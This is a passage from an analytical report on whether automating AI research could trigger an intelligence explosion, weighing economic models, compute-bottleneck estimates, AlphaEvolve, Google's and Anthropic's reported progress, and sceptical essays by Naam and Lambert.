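The fast runs are also hard to believe, because when r starts at 2.4, the shortest doublings take less than five hours, far too little time to train a new model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which developers use some of their gains to shorten training, and the probabilities barely changed. But that version sets no minimum on training time, which keeps shrinking as progress speeds up, so it doesn't address Ord's point about generation time.

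### A tenfold rise in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in pace requires about 8.5 doublings.

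They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, efficiency would be about 500 times its starting level, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that r never falls, that neither data nor computing power runs short, and that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. Most of these assumptions make the calculated progress too fast. However, the calculation also assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is too slow because it implies that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers has no immediate effect. If automation first raised the pace eightfold, as in Davidson and Houlden's median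 case, the further tenfold rise would take about two months.

The value of λ is a more serious problem. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, as if people got in each other's way less when there were more of them. In the standard model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. The data provide little evidence for the value Chan and colleagues use, because effort and efficiency rose together, so the historical data mainly constrain the ratio between λ and β. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues could only estimate that λ was probably between 0.3 and 6.

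This matters because the same r is compatible with very different speeds. Chan and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 1.39. If r stays at that value, the tenfold rise takes 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and about three years if λ is 0.6. The slower case requires 20 doublings, a million-fold gain in efficiency, and r may well fall before then. The estimates of r are therefore better evidence that progress could accelerate than that it would do so within a year or two.

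### More researchers or better ones

These calculations all treat better AI as simply more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster, but the research is still held up until people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

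Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns, and the lower of the two decides the outcome. In symbols, with η for how fast efficiency rises as AI technology improves and μ for how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one task can substitute for progress on another. When σ is close to 1, having a few tasks that only people can do slows research much less. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. Unlike the earlier estimates, this condition doesn't require AI to do all of the research, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

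To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with an assumption about the mix of long and short research tasks to calculate how quickly AI is taking over the remaining work.

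Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both central values are above 1, though the efficiency value only slightly. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80%.

This model describes partly automated research better than a single r does, and its result is less favourable to an explosion than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. But its assumption about task lengths needs testing. If the longest tasks, such as choosing a research direction over several years, are more common or harder to automate than the model assumes, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

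According to Tadepalli's analysis, the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful thing to measure. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. But this applies only within a model that includes the computing power for running AI researchers and omits the computing power for their experiments.

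## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

Testing an idea for training AI better usually requires training a model, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of the models it released.

The software loop doesn't produce chips. If efficiency rose a thousandfold, the same chips could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each would have only a thousandth as much chip time for experiments. Running more researchers can also take chips away from experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. About half of Tadepalli's simulations accelerate, but the simulations assume that AI researchers never have to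 wait for chips to test their ideas.

### How well labour can replace computing power

Extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, σ is 2 if companies use 2% more computing power per researcher when it becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

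The usual formula combines computing power for experiments, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort, F. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). When σ is 0, each input is useless without a matching amount of the other, like left and right shoes.

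Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight and both start at 1, but only labour grows. The table shows how research effort changes.

| | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| No substitution (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double research effort. A similar ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. It is hard to detect from a doubling of labour, because the first three rows differ by only about 10% at that point.

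Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation to work out when fully automated research would accelerate without more chips. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ). If σ is below 1, effort approaches its ceiling and further AI researchers add almost nothing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, so that ideas got easier to find as research advanced. But then a fixed team of human researchers could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

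The Cobb–Douglas case is less favourable to an explosion than it looks. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of an AI company's research spending goes on computing power. That puts γ at about two-thirds, so r would have to be above 3 for an explosion. All their central estimates of r are below 2.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs, the formula implies a simple relationship:

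ln(computing power per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing power) + a constant

Over the decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The slope of a line through the data gives σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, as 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't by itself stop an intelligence explosion.

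However, the companies may also have used so much computing power because their largest models were growing, and an experiment may have to be large to reveal anything useful about a large model. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. This version treats the scale of training as a separate influence on computing power per employee. The relative price then has no detectable effect, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, multiplying AI researchers without adding chips would not speed up research.

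The two versions use data on the same companies, years and prices but lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, companies used more computing power because it was cheap, while in the second they did so because bigger models required bigger experiments.

There is some reason to prefer the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but the estimate changes greatly. The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to be sure. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check.

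But the second version relies more heavily on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what a company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changed. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its computing power for experiments that year suggests a ratio of nine to one, not one to three, though the two figures may count different things as research. A constant error would not matter, but if the ratio drifted over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

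### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

If developers can learn what they need from small experiments, AI labour can grow a lot before computing power limits it. Suppose a company has as much computing power for research as its largest training run uses. It can run one experiment at full size, or a thousand at a thousandth of the size. The small experiments are far more useful if their results hold at full size, but may be useless otherwise.

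In a software-driven explosion, the company would have no new chips, so its largest training runs would stop using more of them. It could keep running the same number of full-size experiments every year. But if labour can't replace those experiments, their fixed number would limit progress however many AI researchers the company had.

The history of language models gives some reason to doubt small experiments. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They trained small models, undoing one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements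 made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. With published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still less than 100 times.

This seems to be because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. When Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, multiplies this by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360 times. The two large changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

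These numbers are extrapolated from experiments whose largest models had 29 million weights, tiny by the standards of 2023. Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in the slope would change the total considerably. The finding that an algorithm's value can depend on scale is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

An automated laboratory that was short of chips might overlook its best ideas if it could test them only at small scale. A change as important as the transformer can look modest in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms look worse than existing ones until someone tries them at scale. Adding AI researchers wouldn't help much if they all had to rely on small tests.

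Some of what looks like algorithmic progress also comes from adding chips. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger models using the same improved transformer design. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with scale, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If the company stopped adding chips, the 63% growth would stop, even though its researchers had become no worse at finding ideas.

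Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but suggest another possible reason for it. Computing power was growing quickly, so companies had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that would use the growing supply well, and little incentive to look for ones that made the most of a fixed supply. AI researchers with no prospect of more chips might look for the second kind and find gains that earlier researchers ignored. The historical record can't rule this out, because computing power grew throughout the period it covers.

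### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers might also get better at predicting how large models will perform from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that this is already possible from very small scales, citing the scaling laws of 2020 and the Chinchilla work of 2022. These are a mixed precedent, because the 2020 laws recommended the wrong balance between model size and training text, partly because they were based on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who still followed them at the scale of 2023 would have needed 3.7 times as much computing power. Still, human researchers corrected the mistake in only two years, and AI researchers might do so faster.

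Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. This removes the bottleneck if tests at that level remain useful. But the same improvement also makes the company's best model more capable. If test models have to keep up with it, each test takes as much chip time as before. Efficiency gains are therefore a good reply to Whitfill and Wu's first version but don't address their second.

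AI could also waste less computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, who expected the time experiments take to limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. But they thought AI could learn much more from the same chips by removing subtle bugs, stopping experiments early and favouring work that needs no large experiments, such as better scaffolds. They guessed, with great uncertainty, that progress might be two to 20 times as fast. Much of this would be a one-time gain from removing existing waste.

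Even a firm limit on the pace of progress may allow a great deal of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example in which σ is about 0.83 and computing power is fixed, so progress can never exceed 32 times its starting pace. In this example, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast. Sceptics usually take their values of σ from the wider economy, which Forethought considers weak evidence about AI research. But even if those values are right, a shortage of chips could prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow several years' worth of progress in a single year.

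### Feedback that adds more chips

Computing power need not be fixed, because better AI can help design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. In 2026 the economists Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled research as a network in which progress in one field speeds up progress in others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the result depends on the combined strength of all the loops, so progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

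In a hypothetical network of only software and hardware, 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, while 1% better hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither field could accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Together they accelerate if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. The effects multiply to 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4) and the shortfalls to 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3), so the pair accelerates. If the effects between the fields were only 0.1 and 0.2, their product would be 0.02, and growth would slow down.

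For larger networks, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects is above 1. This number measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, and in the two examples it is 1.1 and 0.9. Chan and colleagues summarise the economists as finding that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

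These loops could relieve a shortage of chips, but not quickly. Each generation of the hardware loop takes years, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Investors, not customers, currently provide most of the money that AI companies spend. Local opposition can also block construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

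If the supply of chips grew more slowly, AI progress might slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they calculate that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the current trend suggests. They describe their experimental support as limited. The historical support is also limited, because task length and computing power both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with computing power driving progress but doesn't show that it did.

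### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data and should run experiments instead. One proposal was to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. If those with small budgets discovered nearly as much as the others, computing power would be a weak constraint on the loop. If discoveries fell in proportion to budgets, adding AI labour would do little. The budgets would have to differ widely, because a twofold change would affect discoveries by much the same amount across very different values of σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for computing power.

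No one appears to have run this experiment. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed a version of it among the evidence they wanted from AI companies, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers, or simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

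METR (2026) ran the closest published test, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. It compared the gains from spending more on human labour with those from spending more on AI agents and their experiments. Each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but human labour became better value once spending reached somewhere between $0 and $3,000. This fits the idea that extra AI labour soon runs out of useful things to do. But the agents' results came from a single preliminary run, and the agents may have lacked good ideas rather than chips.

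Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. If most work well, small experiments are enough and the case for a bottleneck is weak. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, which is a test of this kind, most improvements seemed to help about as much at every size, but the two that mattered most did not. Confirming this at the scale of the best current models would take as much computing power as training one, so only a few companies could do it.

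A third proposal was to measure the gains from better algorithms and better training data separately. Patel and Han have since done this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the effect of replacing a 2019 model design with a recent one to the effect of replacing 2019 training text with a modern collection. Better data made the larger difference, though they warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Their starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the move to transformers, the largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

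Ho and Whitfill thought such a result could make an explosion less likely, since a company can't get new data just by running more AI researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a data shortage would slow an explosion without stopping it. The effect depends largely on the kind of data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better filtering of web text seems to bring a one-time gain, while AI may be able to build many of the practice problems that models learn from later in training. Making those problems would also take computing power.

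## Google's AI-written code and its steady rate of progress

Without such experiments, the best evidence about AI's effect on real AI research comes from the companies doing that research. Google has published figures on a tool that made its own training cheaper and on the company's overall rate of progress.

### How AlphaEvolve sped up its own models' training

The tool is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced in May 2025. It searches for better algorithms by changing programs and testing the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

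1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other versions and their scores.
3. Language models propose changes. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
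4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version and scores it. It can start with easy tests and drop versions that fail them.
5. Promising versions go into the database, where they can become the starting point for further changes.

The language models can make many mistakes without ruining the search because a computer scores every version. But relying on automatic scoring also limits AlphaEvolve to problems for which somebody can write an automatic test.

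One such problem was speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplied matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of models that powers AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the agent made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The agent also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

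A step that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken a little over 5% of the total, so even reducing the kernel's time to zero would have saved only that much. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team looks for the parts of the system where a speed-up would have the most impact, so this kernel was not a random choice.

### What a 1% saving does for the next model

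A 1% saving lets a three-month training run finish about 22 hours early. Google could instead keep the run at three months and do 1% more training. Training runs have been growing so quickly that an extra 1% equals only two or three days of ordinary growth. The next Gemini would be very slightly better, and so would AlphaEvolve, since Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with better models.

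This is a feedback loop, but a one-time 1% saving only makes training slightly faster. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% before every new generation of Gemini, it would take 69 generations, or more than 34 years at two generations a year, to halve the training time for a model of the same size. For progress to accelerate, each saving would have to make the next one larger or quicker to find. It is hard to see how a model with 1% more training could do that by itself.

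People would also have to keep finding slow parts of the training process and writing tests for them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months on similar preparation in mathematics, discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saves may matter more than the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Google DeepMind said that the agent had reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. A year later, its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a chip's fast temporary memory, when similar work had previously taken people months. The company now uses the agent regularly in chip design, but the update reports no further cut in training time.

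The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development". It may well be the clearest example, but "compounding" is too strong, because no one has yet shown that AlphaEvolve's savings produce further savings.

### Google's October 2026 assessment

AlphaEvolve does narrow work, while other AI tools now write most of Google's code. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, and engineers reviewed all of the AI-generated code.

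If AI were speeding up Google's AI research as a whole, Google's models should be improving faster than before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

Google's internal index of its models' capability had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt. A lasting speed-up in progress should eventually push new models above the old trend, so the steady rise is evidence against such a speed-up.

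This kind of index is a better test than the share of code that AI writes, because it measures the end result. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to turn an idea into a finished model. If AI wrote 75% of the code instantly, the total time would fall by 15%, and progress would be about 18% faster. Time spent reviewing the code would reduce that gain. A change of this size would be hard to see in an index that tracks only a few major models a year.

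People are still closely involved in the programming, too. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that only 11.9% of Google's code changes involved little human interaction. In the other 88%, a person had to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. Outside testing also found a large jump. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an index score of 53 for the model, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 12 points below Argon.

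Google's explanation is plausible. In August 2026, an engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something at Google badly underperforms, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and shifts its computing power and priorities.

But the start of an acceleration would also produce an above-trend score. If Google explains away every such score afterwards, the index can never reveal an acceleration. A stronger test would be to predict, before the company trains the model, how much the extra computing power should raise the score, then check whether the actual gain is larger.

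### Kavukcuoglu's account in November

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, emphasised AI's contribution much more in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not claim that this process runs on its own.

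Ten days earlier, he had said on the company's podcast that AI agents already control some of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that he also thought the laboratory was still far from completing the loop without people.

His statement and the October report can both be true, because AI can contribute to progress without accelerating it. Suppose Google's index has risen by 10 points every year, but would now rise by only 6 without AI because the remaining problems are harder. AI then accounts for 4 of this year's 10 points, which makes it a major factor, but the trend hasn't changed. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement even covers cases where people still do almost all of the work.

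A faster release schedule doesn't by itself show that research is speeding up, because a company can release several models based on similar research close together. Google released four Gemini 4 models in quick succession, with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon. They are compatible if AI contributed to the on-trend gains while computing power and reorganisation explain the rest, but they conflict if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI caused the above-trend gains. Google hasn't disclosed how much of its models' improvement came from automating research, so outsiders can't tell which he meant. The later Gemini 4 models may have benefited more from AI than Argon did.

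### Three explanations for a steady trend

One explanation for Google's steady trend is that AI adds little to the overall pace. It may speed up programming, but researchers still have to wait for experiments or for someone to check the results. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found something similar among more than 600 scientists in many fields. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output.

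Another explanation is that AI adds a lot, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Jones's equation with λ and β both at 0.6, research effort must double every year for efficiency to keep doubling every year. If the number of researchers grows by 40% a year, each researcher must also become about 1.43 times as productive every year. AI could supply all of that improvement without visibly changing the trend. If AI then stopped getting better, annual growth in efficiency would gradually fall from 100% towards 40%.

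This explanation requires something of a coincidence. Google's progress was presumably steady before AI wrote much code, when growing teams and budgets were enough to offset the rising difficulty. If AI's help left the trend unchanged, then either teams and budgets started growing more slowly or the work started getting harder more quickly, by about enough to cancel out that help. Google could check its own records to see whether growth in teams and budgets slowed.

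The effect could also be real but delayed. If a research idea takes nine months to reach a finished model, a speed-up that began in mid-2026 would not appear in the index until spring 2027. But AI was already writing half of Google's new code in autumn 2025, so if AI-written code were what sped up research, some effect should have appeared by October 2026. A delay is more plausible if the speed-up came from agents that run experiments, because those arrived more recently.

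The table shows how the three explanations differ in what they predict.

| | Teams that stop using AI | Efficiency gains in small experiments | Future models on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds little | Slow down slightly | Same pace as before | On trend |
| AI offsets rising difficulty | Slow down a lot | Same pace as before | On trend |
| The effect is delayed | Slow down a lot | Already faster | Above trend |

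Taking AI tools away from randomly chosen teams would separate the first explanation from the other two. To find out whether the effect is just delayed, Google could measure how quickly its researchers find efficiency gains at a fixed amount of computing power, before those gains reach a finished model. The steady trend is not universal, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already accelerating AI development at Anthropic.

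### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is superhuman in some narrow areas and already helps to improve itself. But he thinks this feedback is much too weak to cause runaway acceleration, and he sees no sign of any. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

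Naam estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, k is between about 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to the gains from people and chips.

The best reply is that this strength could change as AI takes over more of the work. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the strength is r multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort when AI gets 1% better. If r is 1.4, in line with estimates from past AI research, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that research effort rises by only about 0.07% to 0.14%. If AI did all the research and effort rose by the full 1%, the strength would be 1.4, well above the threshold.

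Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would cause an explosion. The reply fails if a shortage of chips keeps the response weak after full automation, or if r falls. So today's weak loop is good evidence that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but weaker evidence about what would happen once people were no longer needed.

Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic because the argument depends on many assumptions. He also questions how much the dispute matters in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

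### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says an explosion requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, with bigger gains each time and no loss of efficiency. He expects AI to become central to AI research, but thinks friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He still thinks such progress could produce AI able to replace most remote workers.

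Lambert first objects that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but people may not find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together and improve one ability without damaging others. He says that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance.

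OpenAI's results with its own agents give this objection some support. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). But AIDE²'s improvements carried over to benchmarks it had not used, so optimising a limited set of tasks can sometimes produce broader gains. A reader of Lambert's essay replied that better models will also create better training data, especially in mathematics and programming. That could widen what AI can learn, though it wouldn't by itself solve the problem of balancing many goals.

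Lambert's second objection is that adding more agents helps less and less. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 or 400 every day. He cites Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from doing work in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can divide among themselves, and n is the number of agents. If p is 80%, the work goes 2.5 times as fast with four agents, about 4.5 times as fast with 40, and just under 5 times as fast with 400, and it can't go more than 5 times as fast however many agents are added.

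However, the limit depends heavily on p. If better models raised p to 95%, 400 agents would make the work about 19 times as fast. AI could also take over assigning tasks to other agents. Lambert expects models to have the same difficulty as people, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. This is a good reason to doubt that 10,000 agents will do the work of 10,000 different researchers, but it doesn't permanently limit how much of the work agents can do.

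Lambert's last objection concerns money and office politics. Research computing costs billions of dollars, and he expects people to keep deciding who gets it, however good the models become. He considers this a minor drag on progress. Google has already handed some of these decisions to agents by letting them control part of its research computing power, though it hasn't said how much.

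## The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have roughly doubled its rate of progress in the year to October 2026, while Google's index kept to its old trend. The best evidence is an outside assessment, but most of its supporting data are secret. Two better-known figures, for how much code Anthropic's engineers produce and how productive its staff feel, are much weaker evidence.

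### Code counts and staff surveys

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code into the company's software each day as in 2024. The amount had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

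Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. There is also a limit to how much extra code helps. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites one researcher's account that staff once left some experiments undone because the programming for each could take up to two days. With AI, they try far more ideas, but if they used to try the most promising ones first, the additional ones are worth less on average. If code enters research labour through a Cobb–Douglas formula with a weight of one-third, eight times as much code only doubles the output of that labour, before any delay from a shortage of chips.

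Staff reports of their own productivity have risen even faster. The forum comment *wunan's Shortform* mentions an early survey of heavy users in which the median answer was that AI made them twice as productive, and the mean was above three times. Anthropic gave a figure of four times for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

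It is unclear what such numbers measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several possible meanings. Someone who claims a fourfold gain may mean that this week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. The quantity that matters for research is labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, to get as much done as they now do with AI.

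AI can speed up work much more than it increases the work's value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish ten analyses in a week that would each have taken a week without it. Otherwise, the researcher would have done only the most useful one. If that one is worth half as much as all ten together, AI has doubled the value of the week's work, although the researcher can truthfully report working ten times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that the true labour uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times, far below Anthropic's figure of four times.

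People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) used newer data and found that AI was probably making such developers faster by then. However, many of them no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. The earlier trial still shows that developers' sincere estimates of their own speed can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

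In May, METR (2026) applied this lesson to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A low uplift reported in a staff survey is therefore no more reliable than a high one.

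### Eleven weeks of access

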